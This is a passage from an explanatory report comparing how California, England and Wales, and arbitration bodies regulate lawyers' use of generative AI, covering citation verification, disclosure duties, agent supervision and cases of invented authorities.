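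COPRAC did not accept every suggestion. Midpage, which sells AI legal research software, asked COPRAC in its *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) to remove the reference to AI from the comment on candour. Midpage argued that singling out AI might suggest that lawyers could check other citations less carefully. It also objected that the comment treated all AI tools alike, although tools that retrieve real documents and write from them invent fewer citations. It thought this kind of detail belonged in the *Practical Guidance*, because the Bar can update guidance more easily than comments. Midpage has a commercial interest in lawyers not being afraid of AI. Its worry about other citations also seems overstated, because the proposed comment begins with a duty to verify every cited authority and mentions AI only as part of that duty.

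A more serious problem is that the comment on candour adds a duty to verify that Rule 3.3 itself lacks. The rule prohibits lawyers from *knowingly* making a false statement to a court, and a lawyer who never checked an invented case did not know that it was invented. Rule 1.1 covers incompetence only when it is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A lawyer who makes one ordinary mistake may therefore breach the comment without breaking any enforceable rule.

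The State Bar of California is again taking comments until January 12, 2027, according to its *Public Comment* page. COPRAC would then have to bring the proposals to the Bar's trustees, and the Supreme Court would decide whether to adopt them.

### Agentic AI

Neither the March nor the June proposals mentioned agentic AI, although the Supreme Court had specifically mentioned it. Stephens, who works for the legal technology company Steno, called the omission a deliberate choice and a mistake. A lawyer might have an agent find gaps in an opponent's brief, research counterarguments and draft a reply. If the lawyer has to verify only the final draft, errors in the agent's intermediate steps may go unnoticed, but having to verify every step would mean the agent saves no time. Stephens also pointed out that rules 5.1 and 5.3 were designed for human subordinates, and asked who is supervising when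 an agent runs overnight.

Stephens's July article quoted the March wording on competence, which COPRAC had already replaced. The new wording does little to resolve the problem and may make it worse, because "all aspects" of an agent's use could include each of its intermediate steps. LawNext took a more relaxed view, writing that the duties to verify and supervise would clearly apply to an agent that researched and drafted a brief, whether or not the comments mentioned agents.

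The Bar had already addressed agents in its 2026 *Practical Guidance*, which the trustees approved in May to replace the 2023 version. The guidance has a section on agentic AI and discusses agents under most of its other headings. Lawyers must not let an agent give legal advice or prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. They must not let it communicate with a court, or send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. They must also limit its access to email and client files, and provide more oversight for agents with more autonomy.

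This answers the question about supervision. A footnote says that the duty of competence itself requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents", so the responsibility does not depend on rules written for staff. The guidance is less clear about verification. It makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", which favours the strict reading that worried Stephens. But an agent may make hundreds of small decisions while preparing one document, and the guidance does not identify which ones matter. In August a Los Angeles lawyer, Jonathan Morris, was still raising agentic AI and "proportionate review" with the committee, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *GRSM Partner Jonathan Morris Submits Supplemental Comments to California State Bar* (2026).

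Mohebbi and Brewer defend leaving the rules themselves unchanged. They expect the guidance and the revised comments to be enough until AI raises issues that existing rules do not adequately address, and they accept that the rules may need amending later. The Bar's advice on agents, the newest risk the court named, therefore appears only in a nonbinding document.

The 2026 version also made some of the 2023 advice stricter and some looser. Lawyers now "must", rather than "should", consider telling clients about AI use. The duty to anonymise client information is gone, and lawyers may use a riskier tool if the client gives informed consent. The Bar now treats general AI subscriptions as overhead. Lawyers can pass on the cost of a tool for a particular case if the fee agreement discloses this, and can add a markup only with the client's informed written consent.

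### What SB 574 requires of lawyers

SB 574 first concerned a University of California report on contracting, then faster approval for small houses, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). By January 2026 its author, Senator Thomas Umberg, had turned it into a bill on AI. The Senate passed it 40-0 and the Assembly 75-0. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) cites the law firm Holland & Knight's view that California is one of the first states to regulate lawyers' AI use explicitly. The act takes effect by default on January 1, 2027.

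The act adds section 6068.1 to the Business and Professions Code, which contains the state's law on licensing attorneys. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the final text. The section begins by prohibiting attorneys from delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI, but does not define what that means. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), a law firm's note, predicted that the prohibition would do little to stop lawyers using AI as a tool, though some commentators expected it to transform legal work. The law firm is probably right about a lawyer who edits a chatbot's draft. The prohibition could matter more for an agent that advises clients by itself, although section 6068.1 does not mention agents.

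An attorney who uses generative AI must also keep confidential, personal identifying and other nonpublic information out of any system that other people can access, unless the attorney has authorised those people and they are obliged to protect the information. This would probably rule out a consumer chatbot whose provider can reuse conversations, but allow a product with a strict confidentiality contract. Personal identifying information includes dates of birth, medical and financial details, and the addresses of parties, victims and witnesses.

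The attorney must take reasonable steps to verify AI outputs, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct any errors in material that the attorney uses. This duty applies beyond court papers, for example to a letter of advice to a client. The attorney must also disclose to the court any use of generative AI in documents submitted to it. Bloomberg Law's *California Nears Becoming First to Set Attorney AI Guardrails* reported that violators would face sanctions from the State Bar.

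A separate clause, in section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, lets judges enforce the duty on citations. Section 128.7 is California's counterpart to the federal Rule 11, and its certification covers only what the signer believes after a reasonable inquiry. The new clause prohibits court papers from containing citations that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified", with no exception for honest belief.

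This clause regulates whether lawyers check their citations, while Florida's amended rule regulates the result. A California lawyer who cites a real case without checking it violates the clause, but one who checks carelessly and misses an invented case arguably does not. The clause also covers fewer people than Florida's rule because it refers only to attorneys.

Enforcement under section 128.7 is fairly lenient. A party who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and the same period applies when a judge acts without a request. A lawyer who cites an invented case can therefore avoid sanctions under the section by removing it in time. Any sanction can be no more than is needed to deter repetition. The section does not apply to discovery motions, although the general duty to verify in section 6068.1 still applies to them.

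### Where the wording came from

SB 574 deals with many of the same subjects as the State Bar's guidance but does not codify it. Umberg described the bill as "codifying certain safeguards" for AI use, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee named a court decision and a standard for judges as models for the bill. The committee's analysis of the January version, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), quotes the Bar's guidance only for a passage on the general risks of the technology.

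In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing an appeal full of quotations that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer said he had not known that generative AI often invents legal sources. The court published its opinion as a warning, and one sentence in it became the citation clause almost word for word.

| Element | *Noland* | Final clause in section 128.7 |
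|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | "brief, pleading, motion, or any other paper filed in any court" | The same words |
| Force | "should" | "shall" |
| Source of the citation | "whether provided by generative AI or any other source" | "including any citation provided by generative artificial intelligence" |
| Who must check | "the attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" | "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" |
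| What they must have done | "personally read and verified" | "personally verified" |

The January bill had replaced "should" with a prohibition but still required the attorney to have read the source. Farella Braun + Martel noted that a later amendment removed "read and" and changed "the attorney" to "an attorney". When several lawyers are responsible for a brief, only one of them now needs to have checked a citation, and that lawyer may be able to verify a case by finding it in a database, without reading it. The Second Circuit had taken a stricter view in *Park v. Kim*, in a passage that Midpage quoted to the Bar. It thought lawyers had to read their authorities because there was "no other way" to be sure that they supported the argument.

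The other model was Standard 10.80 of the California Standards of Judicial Administration. It comes from the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, and it covers the use of generative AI by judges in their adjudicative work. The standards are recommendations. According to the Senate committee, Standard 10.80 covers four points:

- keeping confidential and other nonpublic information out of public AI systems
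- not using AI to discriminate unlawfully
- taking reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content
- considering whether to disclose AI use in content provided to the public

The January bill applied all four to lawyers. The last one remains in the final act, and it shows its origin in rules for judges, who regularly write for the public because their rulings are public documents. It is hard to tell what it covers for a lawyer, though it might mean advertising or articles on a firm's website.

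The main evidence of the Bar's influence is the ban on delegation, which was not among lawyers' duties in the January bill. The Bar's 2023 guidance had told lawyers that they could not delegate their professional judgment to AI. But the bill already banned arbitrators from delegating their decisions, so Umberg need not have taken the idea from the Bar. The act also omits most of what made the guidance distinctive, including its advice on fees, supervision and telling clients about AI. Bloomberg Law was therefore right to describe the bill as codifying the Judicial Council's guidance, though that leaves out *Noland*. The nonbinding texts that the legislature made into law came from the courts.

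### What changed between January and September

The final act omits the ban on discriminatory use of AI and the duty to remove biased or offensive content. The January bill had listed many protected characteristics, including race, disability, political affiliation and socioeconomic status. The act does not warn about biased outputs, but the Bar's guidance still does, and other laws against discrimination still apply to lawyers.

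The rule on confidential information became more exact. In January it covered "public" AI systems but did not define "public". The final version replaced that term with a test based on who has access.

The largest addition to the bill was a duty to disclose AI use to courts. The January version only required lawyers to consider disclosing AI use in content for the public. By the summer, the bill required them to disclose it to the court in all submitted documents. Neither *Noland*'s sentence on citations nor Standard 10.80 contains such a duty, and the Bar's guidance only advises lawyers to check whether a court requires disclosure. It is unclear who asked for the duty. In January, before it was added, the Senate committee listed one supporter of the bill, Oakland Privacy, and no known opponents, so that list is no evidence that lawyers accepted disclosure. Legislators seem to have had few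 objections, since Bloomberg Law reported little resistance that summer.

New York's and Florida's courts had rejected such disclosure duties that spring. The New York committee objected that careful checking makes disclosure unnecessary, and that objection applies to California's version too. California's duty is also broad, because the act covers any system that can generate text resembling its training data and sets no minimum amount of use. The Bar's 2026 guidance describes AI as becoming "ubiquitous" in legal services. If so, most filings will soon carry the same disclosure, which will do little to help judges decide which ones to check.

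For part of 2026, the bill would also have required judges to disclose AI use in any ruling or order, whether they or someone else had used it for research or drafting. Legislators replaced that duty with a requirement that the Judicial Council publicly revisit Standard 10.80 and make any changes needed because of newer AI. Lawyers therefore have a statutory duty to disclose, while the standard that inspired much of the bill is still only a recommendation to judges.

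### Overlaps between the act and the Bar's proposals

The act will take effect while the Bar is still collecting comments on its own text, and the two are not fully consistent. Under the Bar's 2026 guidance, a client's informed consent allows a lawyer to put confidential information into a tool that presents material risks. Section 6068.1 has no exception for consent, so a lawyer could follow the guidance and still break the law. The proposed comment on confidentiality has a similar problem, because its test is whether exposing information to a tool creates a substantial risk, whereas the act prohibits using a system with unrestricted access however small the risk is.

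The two also treat courts and clients differently. From January, a lawyer who uses AI to draft a brief will have to tell the judge. Under the comment that COPRAC proposed in June, the same lawyer would only have to evaluate whether to tell the client.

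## England and Wales: the Bar Council, the courts and a proposed practice direction

Lawyers in England and Wales had official advice on AI by early 2024, but they still have no court rule on it. In June 2025 the High Court told the profession that guidance alone was not enough. In October 2026 an advisory body proposed rules that would require declarations about AI from witnesses and experts, but mostly not from lawyers.

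The Civil Procedure Rule Committee makes the rules for civil cases, and practice directions supplement them with details such as the statement that an expert must sign. The Civil Justice Council (CJC) can make neither rules nor practice directions. It is an advisory body under the Civil Procedure Act 1997 (Spencer West, *AI in the Courtroom*, 2026). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it advises the judges, the rule committee and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts.

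### Guidance before 2025

Barristers mainly argue cases in court, while solicitors usually deal with clients and prepare documents. The Bar Council represents barristers and the Law Society represents solicitors, but separate licensing bodies, the Bar Standards Board and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), discipline them.

The licensing bodies warned about chatbots before the Bar Council did. The Bar Standards Board published a blog post on *Mata v. Avianca* in October 2023, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority explained hallucination in a report that November. The Law Society also published a guide to generative AI in late 2023. In January 2024, the Bar Council issued guidance that told barristers not to take the output of language models "on trust" and said it was important to check it. The guidance also warned that a barrister who misled a court by accident would still be "incompetent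 and grossly negligent" and could face discipline.

### *Ayinde v Haringey*

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together, the High Court quoted all of this advice except the Law Society's guide. In one case, a man challenged his local council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision against him. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to provide accommodation during a review, when under the Act it only "may" do so.

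The council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases. The law centre that had hired the barrister sent a reply she had drafted, which called the mistakes "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and referred the matter to the regulators. The barrister denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

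The other case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. According to New Law Journal, the claimant's solicitor admitted relying on his client's research, which included 18 fake cases.

Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the court's judgment, wrote that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a "professional duty" to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or argue in court. Those sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty.

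The judges were firmer than the Bar Council, which had advised that checking was important, but they did not make its guidance binding. They relied on the codes of conduct for barristers and solicitors, which already required competent work and prohibited misleading the court. The guidance mainly helped to show that the risks were well known.

The court also set out the consequences of breaking the codes. A judge who finds false citations will probably refer the lawyer to the regulator, and public criticism alone will rarely be enough. Contempt of court requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so negligence is not enough. The court did not start contempt proceedings in the housing case, although Mountford Chambers, a group of barristers, reports that the court found the threshold for them had been met.

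The judges wrote that there was "no shortage" of professional guidance. They concluded that publishing it "on its own is insufficient to address the misuse of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*, 2025). They called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers, and on regulators, to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands and follows the existing duties. In future misconduct hearings, judges can ask whether those leaders have taken such measures.

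According to Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*, the court also sent its judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, and invited them to consider urgently what else to do. The Inns admit barristers to the profession. The Bar Council updated its guidance that November, a rather modest response given that the court had said guidance was insufficient.

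### The working group's first proposals

At its January 2025 strategy meeting, five months before *Ayinde*, the Civil Justice Council agreed to set up a working group on whether lawyers' use of AI in court documents needed rules, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Sir Colin Birss, a senior judge, chaired the group, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court was his deputy. The Bar Council and the Law Society each had a representative on it.

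The Civil Justice Council's group published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on February 17, 2026, and took comments until April 14. The group treated guidance as a matter for the professional bodies and considered only whether the courts also needed rules. It left out people without lawyers because no professional code covers them. It added the use of AI by expert witnesses, which was not in its original instructions.

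The group proposed no new rules for documents that present a party's case, provided that a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. These include statements of case, which set out a claim or defence, and skeleton arguments, which outline an advocate's submissions. The group thought that AI was becoming so common in legal software that it might soon be difficult to tell when a lawyer had used it. It also thought that declarations of AI use could lead to more questions in court and cause delays. Some American judges, by contrast, require lawyers to disclose or certify AI use.

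The facts of *Ayinde* support the group's doubts about declarations. The barrister denied using AI, and would probably have done the same under a duty to declare it. But in England, as in New York, lawyers' existing duties and plenty of guidance had not prevented fake citations.

The group took a stricter approach to evidence. Witness statements should be in the witness's own words as far as possible. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear large commercial disputes, a practice direction on trial statements already discourages lawyers from asking leading questions and requires them to sign a certificate. The group did not see how a lawyer could use AI to write the text and still meet the aims of that practice direction. It proposed that trial witness statements across the civil courts include a declaration that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing,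 strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Lawyers could still use AI to transcribe what a witness said.

Experts would have had more freedom, because their evidence can properly include material generated by AI. The group proposed that they name any AI tool they used for more than administrative tasks such as transcription, and explain how they used it. It cited a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 experts had used AI in their expert witness work.

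### The Bar Council's response and its critics

In April the Bar Council agreed that lawyers' own documents needed no AI declaration. Barristers are personally responsible for what they sign, however they produced it, and their code already requires them not to mislead the court and to make only properly arguable claims. It saw "no principled basis" for requiring disclosure of AI research when lawyers do not have to disclose their use of established databases, which increasingly include AI. If the courts insisted on a declaration, the Bar Council would accept one like New South Wales's, in which lawyers confirm that their references exist and are accurate and relevant.

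The Bar Council wrote that judges should be able to assume that barristers had followed its guidance. It weakened this position in the same response by writing that courts "cannot necessarily have confidence" in lawyers' understanding of AI and concluding that at least some rules, practice directions or guidance were necessary. It also expected the Bar Standards Board to write specific rules on AI, which would bind barristers through their licences to practise whatever the civil courts decided.

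The Bar Council wanted stricter rules for witnesses than the working group had proposed. It saw no reason to limit the declaration to trial statements, because AI can distort a witness's account at any stage. It was more doubtful about declarations by experts. It reported that some barristers feared experts would include a standard sentence about AI and treat that as enough, without independently checking the AI's output. They also feared that opponents might waste time cross-examining experts on trivial uses, such as an AI thesaurus. These barristers preferred detailed guidance on what to declare.

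In *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers also opposed declarations on documents for which a named lawyer took responsibility. But the Association of Costs Lawyers, whose members deal with disputes over legal bills, argued in *All court documents should include declaration on use of AI* that lawyers, people without lawyers and unregulated staff who draft bills should all declare AI use. Its case is strongest for unregulated staff, since the argument from professional duties does not apply directly to people who have none. The Law Society asked for clearer guidance and wanted the SRA to review its code of conduct, according to New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI*.

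### The final report

The working group's final report, published on October 29, 2026, makes 15 recommendations. The group keeps professional responsibility as the starting point and asks the rule committee for a practice direction to support it. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the practice direction should bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility, and explain the sanctions for misuse. Much of it would therefore restate the duties and powers described in *Ayinde*, making them easier to find.

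| Document | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Bar Council, April 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | Agreed | No declaration |
| Witness statements | For trial, a declaration that AI did not generate or rephrase the content; none for other statements | The same declaration on all statements | Witnesses of fact declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance; lawyers who sign a statement in their professional role do not |
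| Expert reports | Experts explain any use beyond administrative tasks and name the tools | Some barristers preferred guidance | Experts declare AI that generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail for others to test the evidence |
| Lists of documents disclosed to the other side | No declaration | Saw a case for mentioning AI, perhaps after a separate consultation | Depends on a separate review of disclosure |
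| Documents from people without lawyers | Outside the group's remit | Any ban on AI use should apply to them too | The CJC and the rule committee should consider guidance urgently |

The final report agrees with the Bar Council on lawyers' own documents, but the group had already proposed the same thing in February, so the agreement does not show that the Bar Council's response persuaded the group. If the professional bodies influenced this point, they probably did so earlier, through their seats on the group.

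The declaration for witnesses changed more. In February the group wanted the lawyer to make it in most civil courts, but now the witness would. The new test is whether AI "generated or influenced" the substantive content, and the group emphasised that its concern was the result, not the tool. A witness who used AI to correct grammar could presumably still sign. It is less clear whether a witness who let a chatbot rephrase a sentence could sign, because the February wording expressly mentioned rephrasing. The final report also distinguishes witnesses of fact from lawyers signing in their professional role, which seems closer to the Bar Council's view than the distinction between trial statements and other statements.

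The group kept the declaration for experts that some barristers had doubted, but narrowed it. It also dropped the idea of a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Carolino (2026) adds in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the group did not want parties to have to apply for permission to use AI.

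### Advice to experts before any rule

Mrs Justice Smith, the working group's deputy chair, gave the keynote at an expert witness conference in London on November 6, 2026, about a week after the final report. She urged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) describes this as an instruction, but a conference speech is not binding.

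Smith nevertheless warned that experts who do not properly disclose AI that influenced their evidence could face searching questions in cross-examination. She advised them to discuss their planned use of AI with the solicitors who hire them, even if their instructions do not mention AI. She expected the future declaration to cover the expert's method, why AI was appropriate and, in exceptional cases, the tool used.

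In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), which So also describes, an independent social worker had used Microsoft Copilot to write a parenting assessment and other reports. There was no AI rule to apply, but the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the evidence considerable weight. Such evidence is of little use to the people paying for it, so solicitors already have a reason to ask experts about AI. Experts' organisations had also issued advice, including The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

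### What still has to happen

The CJC's recommendations have no legal force. The rule committee has to decide whether to accept them and, if it does, draft the practice direction and settle the wording of the declarations. The Master of the Rolls, the most senior civil judge, formally makes practice directions, and the Lord Chancellor has to approve them. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the current Master of the Rolls and chair of the CJC, called the report's approach "proportionate". Legal Futures describes Birss, who led the working group, as the incoming Master of the Rolls, so he may end up making the practice direction. Adoption therefore seems likely, though the committee could still change the text.

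Even then, the practice direction would apply only to civil proceedings. The family courts, where the Cornwall case was heard, and the criminal courts have their own rules. The report's other main request is that regulators explore joint guidance and include responsible AI use in lawyers' training. That guidance would again be soft law unless the Bar Standards Board or the SRA wrote it into a code of conduct.

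## Arbitration guidelines that bind by agreement

The Civil Justice Council's proposals need the approval of a rule committee, a senior judge and a minister before they can bind anyone in an English court. In arbitration, a tribunal can adopt an AI guideline for a case with one sentence in an order, and companies can write a guideline into a contract before any dispute arises. Two arbitration bodies supplied model wording for this with their guidelines. However, each adoption binds only the people in that case, and often requires them only to be "guided" by the text.

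### How an arbitration gets its rules

Two companies that prefer arbitration to a lawsuit agree, usually in a clause of their contract, to have one or three arbitrators (the tribunal) decide any dispute between them and to accept the decision (the award). The tribunal's power comes from that agreement, so it has authority only over the people who signed the agreement and the disputes the agreement covers.

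Most arbitration clauses also name an institution, such as the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose published rules then become part of the agreement. Those rules leave many details open, which the tribunal settles by issuing procedural orders on how the case will run. An AI guideline can therefore become binding through the contract, the institution's rules or a procedural order.

### The SVAMC Guidelines

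The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) published the first of the two guidelines as a draft on August 31, 2023. Eight members of its AI task force wrote SVAMC's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* (2023). There are seven guidelines:

- Guidelines 1 to 3 apply to everyone and cover understanding the tools, protecting confidential information and disclosing AI use.
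- Guidelines 4 and 5 apply to the parties and their lawyers, who must review AI output for accuracy and must not use AI to falsify evidence or mislead the tribunal.
- Guidelines 6 and 7, which California later drew on for a statute, apply to arbitrators. They must not delegate any part of their mandate to AI, or rely on AI-generated information from outside the case record without telling the parties.

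The drafters could not settle the rule on disclosure, so they offered reviewers two versions and invited them to write a third. Option A listed factors to consider, such as whether someone was relying on AI output in place of a primary source and whether the use was unexpected. Under Option B's simpler test, disclosure might be appropriate when a party or expert used AI to prepare a document they materially relied on and that use could affect the proceedings. They should then name the tool and describe how they used it, including their prompts.

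SVAMC published the final version on April 30, 2024, after a six-month comment period. Guideline 3 now begins by stating that disclosure is "not necessary as a general matter", and leaves decisions to be made case by case. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Draft to Published Version* traces the change to objections from the arbitration community, including some raised at two panel discussions during Paris Arbitration Week in March 2024. Some objectors came from larger law firms that already used AI daily.

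The blog overstates both draft versions by describing them as obligations to disclose. Each said only that disclosure "may be" appropriate, and the draft commentary disclaimed any presumption either way. SVAMC therefore moved from a neutral position to a presumption against disclosure, and some of the people who pressed for this change would have had the most to disclose. They also had a reasonable argument, since the draft warned that disclosure orders could expose lawyers' confidential preparation.

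SVAMC made other parts of the text stricter. The final Guideline 2 includes a duty to redact or anonymise material, "where appropriate", before giving it to an AI tool. SVAMC also added a sentence to Guideline 6 saying that AI must not replace arbitrators' independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence.

The New York and Florida bar opinions interpreted rules that already bound lawyers, but SVAMC had no such rules to interpret and wrote its guidelines for adoption. Under the draft's opening provision, the guidelines apply only if the parties agree to them or a tribunal or institution adopts them. A tribunal can make them apply to everyone taking part in an arbitration by putting the model clause into a procedural order.

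### The Chartered Institute's guideline

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) started work on its AI guideline after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Claire Morel de Westgaver, the new chair of its technology group, proposed the project and led a drafting committee of twelve. In Ciarb's *From Algorithms to Awards*, she explains that the committee wrote about arbitrators' powers rather than particular tools because the technology was changing too fast.

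Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) treats the parties' use of AI as a procedural matter that arbitrators can regulate under their general powers. Disclosure "may be required" if AI could affect the evidence or the outcome, and the tribunal can order it after consulting the parties. A party has no duty to disclose until a tribunal imposes one, although the law firm A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* reported that the guideline requires disclosure in such cases. Arbitrators cannot regulate a party's private use of AI if it does not interfere with the proceedings and the local courts generally allow it.

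Arbitrators face tighter limits than parties. They should consult the parties before using an AI tool and not use it if the parties disagree. They should also avoid giving AI any task, including legal research, that could influence their decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the guideline's encouragement to use AI to improve the quality of decision-making, because research is useful only if it can influence a decision.

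Two appendices contain the texts for adoption.

| Template | Who adopts it | What the parties must do | What the arbitrators must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on AI | The parties, in the arbitration clause or separately | Use only permitted tools for permitted tasks, disclose them, verify the output and protect confidential data | Disclose AI use in advance, verify the output, analyse the case personally and delegate no decisions |
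| Short procedural order | The tribunal, after consulting the parties | Be "guided by" the guideline | Be "guided by" the guideline |
| Long procedural order | The tribunal, after consulting the parties | Disclose any "High Risk AI Use", identify passages that generative AI drafted and certify that no confidential information leaked | Give notice of high-risk uses, invite objections and refrain unless they issue a written decision with safeguards in time |

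The short order makes the guideline more binding without making it more precise. Everyone in the case "shall be guided by" the guideline, but most of its provisions are about what people "may" do or "are encouraged" to do, so a breach would be difficult to prove. The long order is much more exact, with deadlines of seven and fourteen days, although the tribunal still has to fill in the list of high-risk uses.

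The template agreement is the strictest of the three, but its last clause gives the guideline priority if the two conflict. A party that failed to disclose a tool could argue that the guideline, under which disclosure "may be required", overrides its firm duty under the agreement. Parties who want the stricter duty would be better off reversing that clause.

### AI in the institutions' own rules

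An institution can reach far more cases than a single tribunal because its rules apply to everyone who names it in a contract. The rules of KCAB International (2026), the international centre of the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under Article 16.5, the tribunal "is encouraged to discuss with the parties" the implications of AI tools and guidelines for their use by parties or arbitrators. The tribunal and parties can use that discussion to adopt a guideline, but the article does not specify one. Another article, which has more force but does not mention AI, allows tribunals to allocate costs, draw adverse inferences and take other steps to protect the integrity of the arbitration.

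The ICC left AI out of its new rules, which took effect on June 1, 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New ICC Rules Are Not Silent About Their Own AI Silence* defends the omission because a rulebook revised every few years is poorly suited to a technology that changes every few months. The rules already require tribunals to make every effort to produce an enforceable award, and let them use procedural techniques from the ICC's separate guidance. An ICC task force is studying AI, so its advice could reach tribunals without a change to the rules, but the essay concedes that this framework is "simply empty" so far.

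The essay also draws a test for AI from the ICC's advice on tribunal secretaries, the assistants who help arbitrators with a case. Secretaries may do research, check citations and draft the factual parts of an award, but may never make the decision. Under the same test, arbitrators could use AI for search and transcription without disclosing it. They would have to disclose and check AI summaries and drafts, and could not have AI weigh the evidence even if the parties consented. Not everyone accepts this limit. According to A&O Shearman, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has launched an AI arbitrator for construction cases decided only on documents.

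### The precedent of the IBA evidence rules

Arbitrators were adopting guidelines by procedural order long before AI. The best-known example is the International Bar Association's Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration, issued in 1999 and revised in 2010. They cover requests for the other side's documents, written witness statements and experts, and they allow tribunals to draw adverse inferences from evidence that a party withholds. The rules are not binding in themselves, but parties and tribunals can adopt them in whole or in part, or use them as guidelines. The law firm Freshfields took part in SVAMC's consultation, and its *AI and arbitration* places SVAMC's guidelines in the same body of soft law.

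In a 2012 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, respondents reported that the evidence rules were used in 60% of arbitrations, in 53% as guidelines and in 7% as binding rules. The rules became routine mainly because arbitrators kept consulting them, and most tribunals saw no need to commit themselves to every provision. Ciarb's short order follows the more common practice by using the words "guided by". If AI guidelines succeed in the same way, most tribunals will treat them as a reference and few parties will have a right to enforce them.

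### A worked example: invented authorities

Suppose a Danish food company buys packaging machines from a Korean manufacturer. The machines break down, and the buyer starts an arbitration. The tribunal's first procedural order uses Ciarb's short template. Four months later, the manufacturer's lawyers file a brief citing three court decisions that the buyer's lawyers cannot find.

The tribunal would begin by asking for copies of the cases, as the council's solicitor did in *Ayinde*. If the manufacturer's lawyers admit that a chatbot supplied them, they may not have broken a duty to disclose. The short order imposes no such duty, and under the long order it would depend on whether the tribunal had listed AI legal research as a high-risk use. Under either order the lawyers remain responsible for the brief, because the guideline preserves whatever responsibility they would have had without AI.

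If a party breaches an order on AI, Ciarb advises arbitrators to assess the effect on the proceedings and then choose a remedy. They can make further rulings, draw adverse inferences or take the breach into account when they decide who pays the costs. Adverse inferences don't suit invented cases well. If a manufacturer hides a maintenance log in a dispute over failed machines, the tribunal can infer that the log was damaging, but a fictitious judgment is not evidence of why the machines failed. The tribunal would probably disregard the invented citations, require a corrected brief and make the manufacturer pay for the time the buyer's lawyers spent on them.

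If the tribunal had adopted SVAMC's text, Guideline 4 would make the manufacturer and its lawyers responsible for any uncorrected AI errors. The draft commentary distinguishes honest mistakes that survive a reasonable review from errors that distort the law or the evidence, and leaves the response to the tribunal. For fabricated evidence, which Guideline 5 covers, the commentary suggests excluding the evidence and adjusting costs.

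A tribunal could probably do most of this without an AI guideline, using general powers such as those in the Korean rules. Adopting one warns the parties in advance, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to call a costs order unfair. But tribunals cannot suspend a lawyer or punish contempt. In many places they also cannot order a lawyer to pay costs personally, because the lawyer did not sign the arbitration agreement. The client pays and can try to recover the money from its law firm. Arbitration is also usually private, so other lawyers may never hear about the case.

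### When a breach threatens the award

The winner of an arbitration may need a court to collect the money, often in another country. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states, requires courts to enforce foreign awards unless one of the grounds in its Article V applies. A court where the arbitration took place can also set the award aside, in many countries on similar grounds. The grounds include:

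- The losing party could not present its case.
- The procedure departed from what the parties had agreed.
- Enforcing the award would violate public policy.

A mistake of law is not on the list, nor is misconduct by a party's lawyers in itself. The manufacturer's invented cases would therefore not endanger the award if the tribunal caught them and responded fairly. But if the tribunal threw out the entire defence without hearing an explanation, the manufacturer could argue that it had been unable to present its case. Ciarb's advice that tribunals let the parties comment before penalising a failure to disclose helps prevent this.

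The award is in more danger if the tribunal does not notice the invented cases and bases its reasoning on them. The Superior Court of Quebec's decision in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) shows how a court might react. A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and in August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of disagreement had come too late. The provider and its association asked the court to annul the award, which relied on cases and legal scholarship that did not exist.

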